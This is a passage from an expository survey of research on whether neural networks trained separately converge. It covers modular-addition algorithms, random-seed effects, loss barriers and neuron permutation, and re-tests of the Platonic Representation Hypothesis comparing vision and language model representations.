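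McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with fitted waves in several architectures, and many of the networks still answered every sum correctly. This is good evidence that the waves capture what the networks compute. The claim that all these networks share one algorithm is harder to test, because the template leaves many details unspecified. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to a search procedure that two programmers can implement with different data structures.

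### Does Clock exist?

Largely the same researchers then challenged the distinction itself. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons. These have the form

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂).

If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron, the neurons encode a and b only through the sum of their two points on the circle. These sums fill a disc, as Pizza requires. If the phases are independent, the neurons keep the two points separate, which produces a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut.

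Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and found that phases were nearly equal with both fixed and ordinary attention. They also found the disc in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that Clock as originally described is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added or averaged, learned the torus.

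This is strong evidence that the two kinds of transformer start the calculation in nearly the same way. Later layers could still process the disc differently, though, and the gap between 0.17 and 0.85 in Zhong and colleagues' measure needs an explanation. Yip and colleagues partly explain it. They found that Pizza networks also use waves at twice their main frequencies to compensate for opposite numbers, which makes their final scores look more like Clock's. The final scores are therefore not a reliable way to tell which algorithm a network uses.

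### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every combination can be undone. Another example is the set of ways to shuffle a list, where combining two shuffles means performing one after the other. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn every group the same way, using its *irreducible representations*. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination, and it is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. The irreducible representations for modular addition correspond to the frequencies.

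According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and colleagues later analysed networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found that the networks used cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the proposed universal algorithm. They conjecture that approximate cosets are the common structure in all groups, but their experiments covered only modular addition.

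However, the two descriptions can overlap. One irreducible representation of shuffles assigns +1 to those made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. These two sets are cosets, so a neuron that uses this representation also distinguishes between cosets. Finding one structure in a network's weights therefore doesn't rule out the other.

A second paper from He's group, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), provides the strongest theoretical support for the representation side. It proves that, for any finite group and almost every random start, each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if it has one). If the order of combination doesn't matter, as in addition, the neuron settles on the representation that is dominant at the start. The proof again assumes squared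 activation, complete data and an idealised form of training. For groups in general, *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the choice of representations varies with the random seed, and that researchers still learn which ones were chosen only after training.

### When two networks count as the same

Even in modular addition, the number of different solutions depends on what we count as a difference. If we count each set of frequencies as a different solution, a network for p = 59 that uses exactly three of the 29 possible frequencies has 3,654 possible solutions.

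Many of the 3,654 sets of three frequencies become identical if we relabel the numbers. Multiplying every number by the same d, modulo 59, preserves sums, because da + db = d(a + b), but it changes the frequency of every circle. A suitable d turns any one frequency into any other, and McCracken and colleagues use this to compare neurons with different frequencies. A relabelling changes all three frequencies in a set at once, so it can't turn every set into every other set. The sets fall into 126 types, and no relabelling turns a set of one type into a set of another.

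Relabelling also shows why every frequency has the same chance of winning a given neuron when p is prime and the network trains on all the sums. Relabelling doesn't change the distribution of the random starting weights, so that distribution can't favour a frequency. In a network with 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, each frequency should win about 47 neurons, and the chance that any frequency is missing is less than one in 10²⁰. We can therefore predict without the starting weights that all 11 frequencies will appear, but we need those weights to predict which neuron gets which frequency.

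A composite modulus has less symmetry than a prime one. For n = 66, McCracken and colleagues found that networks preferred frequencies that share a factor with 66, which give exact cosets. In their second paper, He and colleagues prove that all frequencies are equally likely even for composite moduli, but only for their two-layer network under idealised training.

Two networks that answer every sum correctly can behave differently once someone modifies them. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, it always failed on pairs with certain differences a − b, and the frequency of the remaining circle determined which differences.

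## The same network trained from different random seeds

For modular addition, researchers can list the possible frequencies in advance and check which ones a network has learned. They have no such list for networks that recognise photographs or process text, so they train several networks that differ only in their random seed and compare the results.

### Matching neurons across networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different random initialisations in *Convergent Learning*, an early study of this kind. The networks closely followed AlexNet, an influential 2012 design, and learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their accuracy on a separate set of test photographs was almost equal, ranging from 58.65% to 58.84%.

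To find out whether the networks had learned the same features, Li and colleagues recorded how strongly each neuron responded to these test photographs. They then calculated the correlation between each neuron's responses and those of every neuron in the same layer of another network. Two neurons have a high correlation if they respond to the same images, even if one always responds more strongly than the other.

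In the first layer, 17% of one network's neurons had no correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in the other network. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Features close to the input therefore recurred much more reliably than those in the middle of the network.

A neuron without a counterpart may still carry information that the other network has. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that represents faces with six neurons and another that uses five, which leaves one of the six without a partner. They tested this by predicting each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network. In the first two layers a few neurons were enough, on average about 4.7 in the first and 2.5 in the second. In the deeper layers the predictions were poor even with every neuron available. This could mean that the deeper features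 were unique to each network, or that the method failed to find the relationship.

### Why equivalent networks can look different

Neurons have to be matched because their order is arbitrary. Take a network with two hidden neurons that computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

The first neuron's input weight is 1, the second's is −1, and both output weights are 1. If we swap the neurons, the input weights become −1 and 1, but the network still computes |x|, a property called *permutation symmetry*.

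Averaging the two networks' parameters sets both input weights to 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x, although both original networks were perfect. If the data points are x = 1 and x = −1, the mean squared error rises from 0 at one network to 1 halfway between them, then falls back to 0 at the other.

The height of this rise is the *loss barrier*. For two networks with parameters A and B and similar losses, it is

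max L((1 − s)A + sB) − ½(L(A) + L(B)),

where s runs from 0 to 1. Two networks are *linearly connected* if the barrier is about zero. Researchers often say that such networks lie in the same "loss basin", which is a region of low loss and not a basin of attraction.

Two networks with a barrier on the straight line between them may be connected by a curved path of nearly constant loss. Earlier work found such paths between image classifiers trained from different starts. The barrier is still a useful test, because it shows whether averaging the two networks would produce one that works.

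### Reordering neurons before comparing

In the two-neuron example, undoing the swap removes the barrier. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that reordering neurons would also remove the barrier between most networks trained by SGD, if we can find the right order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) tested this conjecture. A 50-layer residual network has about 10^55,109 possible orders, too many to try, so the paper introduced three faster methods.

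One method matches neurons by their activity, much as Li and colleagues did. Another compares only the weights. It reorders B's neurons one layer at a time to make their weights as similar as possible to A's, and keeps going through the layers until nothing changes. The third method, which takes the most computation, searches for an order that gives the network halfway between A and B a low loss.

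All three methods removed the barrier for networks trained on MNIST. On the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs, barriers remained between networks of standard width. They shrank as Ainsworth and colleagues widened the networks, and disappeared for wide residual networks. On ImageNet the barrier fell by 67%. Matching also failed early in training, so separate runs become connected as the networks learn.

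When a barrier remains, the method may have missed a better order of the units. But Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of solutions for which no order removes the barrier. SGD doesn't produce these solutions, so the example doesn't contradict the conjecture, but it means that permutation symmetry alone can't explain the method's successes. Training must also favour solutions that can be connected without a barrier once their units are reordered.

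The results may also depend on the details of the experiment. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports that merging networks with this approach reduced performance much more than Ainsworth and colleagues had found.

### Copying a partly trained network

Copies of a single network start with their neurons in the same order, so differences in starting order can't cause a barrier between them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues used copies to find out when chance stops affecting where training ends (*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, 2019). They trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different data orders and different random changes to the images. The design resembles the citrate experiments, in which Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from samples frozen at different times.

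When the researchers made the copies before training began, most pairs ended with a large barrier between them, and the averaged network halfway along the line did no better than random guessing. When they made the copies later, the barrier shrank and eventually vanished. The table gives the earliest copying time for which the error on test images rose by less than two percentage points along the line, which Frankle and colleagues counted as no barrier.

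| Network | Images | Training completed before copying |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues gave every copy of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run, regardless of when it was made, and the results hardly changed.

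For these networks, the early steps therefore determine which linearly connected region a run ends in. How many steps this takes depends on how error is measured. When Frankle and colleagues measured it on training images instead of test images, ResNet-50 became stable later and Inception-v3 didn't become stable at any point they tried.

### Changing a single weight

The copies in that experiment received different random batches for the rest of training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this noise in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on identical batches with exactly repeatable calculations, so any later difference had to come from that change.

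At the start of training, changing a single weight of ResNet-20 was enough to produce a barrier between the two finished networks. Such a change had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. This is consistent with the figure of 3% of training that Frankle and colleagues found for ResNet-20, since using different batches at every step disturbs a run far more than one small change.

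Ly and Gong, who studied riddled basins, also found that a tiny change to a starting point could alter the end state. Kwok and colleagues found that this extreme sensitivity is brief, at least when measured by barriers. They also found that the distance between the two copies did not grow exponentially over training, as it would in a simple linear model of instability. They did not identify the mechanism.

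A slower increase in the learning rate at the start of training, larger batches and a wider, shallower network all made the outcome less sensitive. Combining the wider network with the slower increase reduced sensitivity more than either did alone, but changes at the very beginning of training still produced barriers.

Kwok and colleagues then asked whether the diverging copies differed only in the order of their neurons. Matching the neurons did not reduce the barriers. Copies with higher barriers between them also tended to have less similar representations of the same images in their last layers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, though they can't rule out that a better matching would lower the barriers.

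This conclusion is compatible with Ainsworth and colleagues' success, which depended on unusually wide networks. Even linearly connected networks, with zero barrier between them, can classify individual images differently.

### When the initial scale stops mattering

Networks can end far apart yet have similar accuracy, so how long the initial weights affect performance is a separate question. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the random initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5 times a standard setting and averaged accuracy over ten seeds at each scale. They define *initialisation memory* as the difference between the highest and lowest of these averages.

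They trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images. All the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, but average test accuracy was 85.0% at the smallest scale and 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this gap. With Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter, the gap was 4.3 percentage points. With a well-tuned standard recipe for SGD, including a higher learning rate, momentum and weight decay, the gap was 0.0 points and accuracy reached 94.2%.

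Das and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that multiplies two parameters, a and b, like Liang and Montúfar's. Gradient flow conserves a² − b² however long it runs, but weight decay shrinks it by a factor of

e^(−2T),

where T is the strength of the weight decay multiplied by the sum of all the step sizes. The number of passes through the data is therefore a poor measure of how much of the starting state remains.

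In one ResNet-9 set-up, T was about 0.94 (ignoring the gradual reduction in the learning rate). For that value, the formula predicts that 15% of the starting difference would remain in the two-parameter model, and ResNet-9's accuracy varied by 17.4 points across initial scales. With five times the weight decay, the formula predicts that less than 0.01% would remain, and the accuracy gap fell below one point. The formula isn't proven for ResNet-9, but it gives the right order of magnitude for how much weight decay is needed.

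These results concern the scale of the initial weights, not the choice of seed. Frankle and colleagues also trained copies of ResNet-20 with a high learning rate and momentum, and copies that separated at the start still ended in different regions. A good training recipe can therefore make accuracy independent of the initial scale without making every run end at the same network.

### Similar test scores, different rules

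Differences between seeds matter most on inputs unlike the training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

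On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples. They would have agreed on less than three quarters if their mistakes had been independent. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words overlap will predict that it does. On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. On another type, in which one of the nouns came with a phrase such as "behind the manager", it ranged from 4% to 76%.

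The copies performed alike on some kinds of new sentence. All of them scored between 0% and 4% on passive sentences, where they wrongly treated "The senators were helped by the managers" as implying that the senators helped the managers. All of them were also accurate on sentences for which the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer. We could therefore have predicted the results on passives from a single run, but not the results on the sentences about the doctor and the lawyer.

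The training data probably contained too few sentences that distinguish the shortcut from a better rule. As in linear regression with more weights than data points, several solutions fit the data, and you can't tell from the training score which one a run has found. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that are about equally attractive, so small differences in the initial weights or the data order determine which one a run reaches. Training on a wider range of sentences could make the outcome more consistent.

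According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later divided the 100 models into those that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences and those that failed badly. Loss barriers separated the models into essentially the same two groups. In this case, we could predict a lot about how a model treats new sentences from the region its training run ended in, but not from its ordinary test score.

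More pretraining doesn't always make the result of further training more predictable. Kwok and colleagues started from versions of BERT pretrained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps and changed the weights slightly during later training. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining ended with the largest barriers. They saw a similar effect in OLMo, a larger language model, when they trained it on mathematics problems. Longer pretraining did make the outcome more stable for image classifiers.

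Even a difference in ordinary test scores may be weak evidence of which seed is better. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of test examples. Most of the variation came from which examples happened to be in the test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so some of its runs really were worse than others.

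### Language models trained from scratch

McCoy and colleagues' models all started from the same pretrained weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 language models whose pretraining also varied by seed, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed determined both the initial weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

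Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar for models of the same size trained from different seeds. The two exceptions, both with 410 million parameters, were also the only runs whose loss jumped suddenly during training. Simple classifiers could extract a consistent amount of information about grammar and meaning from the models' internal activity across seeds.

The individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

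κ = (agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, κ between seeds was about 0.5. If a question has four equally popular answers, this means that two models choose the same one about 62% of the time. A forecaster could therefore predict a new run's overall score fairly well from earlier runs, but would often be wrong about its answer to a particular question.

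Agreement was higher early on. It peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked more closely at this pattern in five of the ten seeds at each size. They compared the probabilities that two models gave to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

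Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)),

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for token s. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical. If one model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8, it is about 0.83.

For the first 16 steps, all the models spread probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. Between steps 16 and 256 they learned how common each token is, and their predictions became much more alike. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use the preceding text, and their predictions moved apart. After that the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

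The models' predictions improved throughout, even while the models were diverging. This is possible because two models that ignore the context can agree closely and both predict poorly. When they start to use the context, each may learn about different passages first, which improves both models but reduces their agreement.

How closely the trained models agree also depends on the kind of word. Fehlauer and colleagues found that frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", had similar probabilities across seeds. The probabilities of nouns, verbs and adjectives varied more. On rare tokens, the models differed more after training than before it.

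Since larger models converged again faster, seeds might matter less in much larger models. These experiments only go up to 410 million parameters, so they can't confirm that, while the original Pythia models go up to 12 billion. The five largest models that Fehlauer and colleagues compared also appear to include one of van der Wal and colleagues' two unusual runs.

In these language models, the answers to individual questions settle late. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers during training with its own final answers. After 10,000 steps, or 7% of training, agreement (κ) was still only about 0.5, the same as between finished models from different seeds. At that point, a run's current answers predicted its final answers about as well as a finished model from another seed did.

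## Do vision and language models converge on one representation?

At each size, van der Wal and colleagues' ten language models shared a design and training text. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much bolder proposal that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even if they differ in architecture, training objective and *modality* (the kind of data they learn from, such as images or text).

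The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a dog on a beach and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene. Huh and colleagues expect a network that models either images or text well enough to capture the world behind them. Vision models and language models should therefore come to represent that world in similar ways.

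The hypothesis concerns agreement between runs, since every network in these studies has already finished training. It also predicts that agreement will rise as networks become larger and more capable. If agreement ever became complete, we could predict a new network's representation from existing ones without knowing its seed, architecture or even what kind of data it learned from.

### Two ways to measure agreement

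Researchers give images to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then check whether the same items end up close together in both. They compare these relationships among items because the two networks' vectors can't be compared number by number. One network may use 768 numbers for each image and another 4,096 for each caption, and nothing links the first number in one list to the first in the other.

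*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* measures how much two networks agree on which items are most similar. For each item, we list the k items whose vectors are closest to its own in each network, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average over all items.

Suppose two models each place six items along a line.

| | Dog | Wolf | Car | Bus | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
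| Model A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

With k = 1, the overlap is 1, because every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models. With k = 2, the dog's neighbours are the wolf and the car in model A, but the wolf and the apple in model B, so the two lists share one item out of two. The same is true for the other five items, so the overlap is 0.5.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses all the pairwise similarities at once. We subtract the average vector from every item's vector and then take the inner product of each pair of items. If aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ are the results for items i and j in the two models, then

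CKA = Σ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ / √(Σ aᵢⱼ² · Σ bᵢⱼ²).

CKA is 1 if one table of inner products is a multiple of the other, so rotating a representation or scaling it evenly doesn't change the score. When each item has only one coordinate, as here, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' coordinates, which is about 0.26. Every item has the same nearest neighbor in both models, even though the overall layouts match poorly.

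### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models using photographs of scenes. They grouped the models by average performance on other visual tasks and measured how much their representations overlapped within each group. The strong models had much more similar representations than the weak ones. The models varied in architecture, objective and training data, but the strongest may have had more of these in common. The comparison can't separate that from the effect of competence.

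The second experiment compared language models with vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, with k = 10. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. One of the vision models was DINOv2, which learned from images without captions or labels. Language models that overlapped more with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

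Overlap was higher for CLIP, a vision model trained on images paired with text. It fell when CLIP was trained further to classify images, so the training objective affects overlap, as well as the model's strength.

The overlap was low. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and got 0.135. This means the two models shared an average of 1.35 of each item's ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours, so the agreement is real, but the models are far from sharing a single representation. The case for eventual convergence depends on the upward trend continuing.

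### Scores that rise without any agreement

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how much of the trend would appear if the networks had nothing in common. They shuffled the captions so that each image was paired with the wrong text. Any remaining similarity must be due to chance.

For neighbour overlap, the expected chance score is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. With k = 10 and 1,024 items, it is about 0.01 for every model. For CKA, the chance score depends on the *width* of the representations, the number of values in each vector. If both models produced pure noise of width d, CKA would be about

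d/(n + d).

In Gröger and colleagues' comparisons, the ratio of width to number of items ranged from 0.19 to 8, so pure noise would give CKA scores from about 0.16 to 0.89. Real representations are less spread out than noise, which makes their chance scores lower. But wider models still get higher scores even when their representations are no more similar, and more capable models tend to be wider.

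Searching through layers adds to the problem. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reported the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768. If the scores were independent noise, the best of 144 would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of 768 about 3.2. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper models still have an advantage.

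To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole procedure on shuffled data, including the search for the best layers. They take the score c that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed and convert the real score s into

(s − c)/(1 − c),

or zero if s is below c. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17, while a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby items showed no agreement after the correction, so the models matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart those items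 were.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement because two networks with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse isn't true, as the six items on a line show.

### From 1,024 items to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues question whether those neighbourhoods are local. In a set of only 1,024 varied images, the ten nearest neighbours of an image of a car may include almost anything with wheels. Two models can then produce the same neighbours simply because the set contains nothing closer.

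They kept the 1,024 original items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, after removing near-duplicates. With 15 million items, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. At k = 10, the two models shared about one neighbour for every twelve queries. One of the paper's illustrations suggests why. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model may find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car in a different pose, and both are sensible neighbours.

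An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, which is ten in 15 million. Koepke and colleagues reply that exceeding chance isn't the relevant test, because two identical representations would have an overlap of 1 in a collection of any size.

Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so enlarging a collection does not automatically cause the fall. Each modality therefore has a fine structure that different models can capture, but this structure differs between text and images.

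Overlap between vision and language models stayed steady as the collection grew when k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, was kept at 1% of the items. For a collection of one million, k was 10,000. At that collection size, stronger language models overlapped more with DINOv2 at k = 10,000, but no longer did at k = 10.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the 2024 trend held for newer models. They tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 items and extended the line fitted to the older models. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than guessing their average overlap would have, and overlap seemed to level off. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the line still explained 30% and 49% of the variation. The vision model was always a version of DINOv2, so overlap might level off at a higher value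 with better vision models.

In real data, one picture can fit many captions and one caption can fit many pictures. When Koepke and colleagues added up to a dozen generated images for each text, neighbour overlap fell. An image's nearest neighbours were now other images made from the same text, while the texts had no equivalent group of close neighbours. Koepke and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the measure, since it penalises uneven data as well as real disagreement between the models.

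### Would better captions close the gap?

Captions leave out most of what a picture contains, which could explain the disagreement. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. They measured agreement with CKA and with *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which ranks the distances between all pairs of items in each model and correlates the two rankings.

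Longer captions made vision and language representations more similar, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Beyond that, the CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of that between two vision models, but the RSA was only 51–58%. CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which a representation varies most. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions, the RSA between vision and language was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Each model ordered items consistently along the weaker directions, so those directions weren't noise.

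Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Another of their results fits this less well. When they compared images only with others in the same ImageNet class, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the level between vision models. When they compared only the average positions of the classes, agreement was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The gap relative to vision models was therefore about as large between categories as within them. The collapse in the 15-million-item collection is better evidence that the details differ.

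### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbour overlap, which is local and ignores distances, with CKA, which is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two measures therefore differ in two ways, so the trend in CKA might have faded either because CKA is global or because it depends on distances.

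To separate these explanations, they used a global measure that ignores distances. It is based on the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share, regardless of how long those links are. In the six-item example, both trees link the dog to the wolf, the car to the bus, and the apple to the pear. Model A's tree also links the wolf to the car and the bus to the apple, while model B's links the wolf to the apple and the pear to the car. The trees share three of their five links, so the score is 0.6.

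Tree overlap was above chance in all of the same 204 pairs of models, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. It generally rose with model size and correlated at 0.97 with neighbour overlap.

You and colleagues then added distances to both measures. A neighbour or link that two models share no longer counts as 1, but as

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale, and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, a shared link counts as 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01.

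As τ shrank, the local and global scores fell by nearly the same proportion. At τ = 0.1 they were 39% and 35% of their original values, and at τ = 0.01 both were just under 6%. The link with model size also weakened at both scales, which is more informative because a stricter tolerance can only lower the scores. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

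### What the re-tests disagree about

The three re-tests use many of the same models and the same 1,024 images. Their interpretations of the measurements differ, but the measurements themselves are not in dispute among them.

Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues still found is agreement about coarse categories. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the set, and overlap stays stable in larger collections when the neighbours are kept at that proportion. With ten neighbours out of millions, agreement between vision and language nearly vanishes. If so, the agreement that survived the correction and the global trend that faded both reflect the same coarse overlap. Their objection to the word "local" seems right, but it doesn't overturn Gröger and colleagues' main result that CKA's rise with capability owed a lot to width and depth.

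The CKA results also conflict less than they appear to, because a score can be high without rising. Gröger and colleagues found that corrected CKA hardly rises as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues found that it is already high for good models with long captions.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute parts of all four papers. They argue that the original hypothesis is about the strongest kind of agreement, in which all distances match, but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest kinds. Each item could have the same neighbours in two models even if the distances were very different.

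They also think that Gröger and colleagues' correction may have removed a real trend. The correction uses the best score over all pairs of layers. On shuffled data, that score depends on whichever pair has the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the best real score. If CKA rises from 0.50 for a small model to 0.60 for a large one, but the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.48, the corrected score falls from 0.29 to 0.23.

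Shi and colleagues observed such reversals. Among the LLaMA models, the correlation between CKA and size went from 0.68 before the correction to −0.85 after it. In the Pythia family, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold, the correlation barely changed (0.93 before, 0.89 after). When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

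This is a good reason not to treat the global trend as refuted, but it doesn't establish the trend. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for statistical significance. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues limit extreme values before scaling every vector to the same length. With that method, the correlations between model size and agreement in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues only scaled the vectors, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. So even the trend in neighbour overlap, which survived the other re-tests at this scale, can reverse after a seemingly minor change in how the vectors are prepared.

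Their objection to You and colleagues concerns the spanning tree. Every such tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the six-item example, all three shared links are nearest-neighbour links, and the two links that connect the groups differ. In real pairs of vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats neighbour overlap at k = 1, which helps explain why the two measures correlate so closely. The remaining links agreed more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues found no reliable rise in this agreement with model size. The evidence for shared global structure is therefore much weaker than the overall tree score suggests.

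Finally, they attribute at least part of the collapse of overlap in Koepke and colleagues' large collections to the change of scale, since ten neighbours cover a smaller region when the collection is denser. Koepke and colleagues say much the same, and intended the larger collections as a test of finer agreement. But the change of scale applies equally to pairs of language models, whose overlap fell far less.

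### Untrained networks can look alike

Shuffling the captions gives the similarity score expected from unrelated data, but it doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from training. Two untrained networks given the same sentences may also represent them similarly, because the sentences share words and the networks share a design. Shuffling would destroy that similarity, so the corrected score would include it as real agreement.

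*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models with randomly initialised versions of the same models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA between networks was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap at k = 5 was also higher for the untrained networks, at 0.592 against 0.435. Chance overlap would be below 0.01, so the untrained networks' representations reflected real structure in the text. Usama and Chang infer that a shared architecture creates much of the similarity and that training makes models less similar.

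The size of the gap is doubtful, however. Elsewhere in the same paper, trained models have an average CKA of 0.83 on problems that most of them solve and 0.90 on problems that most of them fail. Those values would make the CKA of trained and untrained networks roughly equal. The choice of layers may explain the discrepancy, because CKA varied greatly with depth.

The higher score on failed problems is some evidence against the idea that competence drives convergence. It appeared in tests of science and common misconceptions, but barely in a test of common sense. The pattern reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest, as a post hoc explanation only, that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike.

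All these comparisons were between language models, so we can't infer from them whether an untrained language model would match a vision model. But they show that a high score between two models of similar design isn't enough to establish that training made their representations alike.

### Translating without a dictionary

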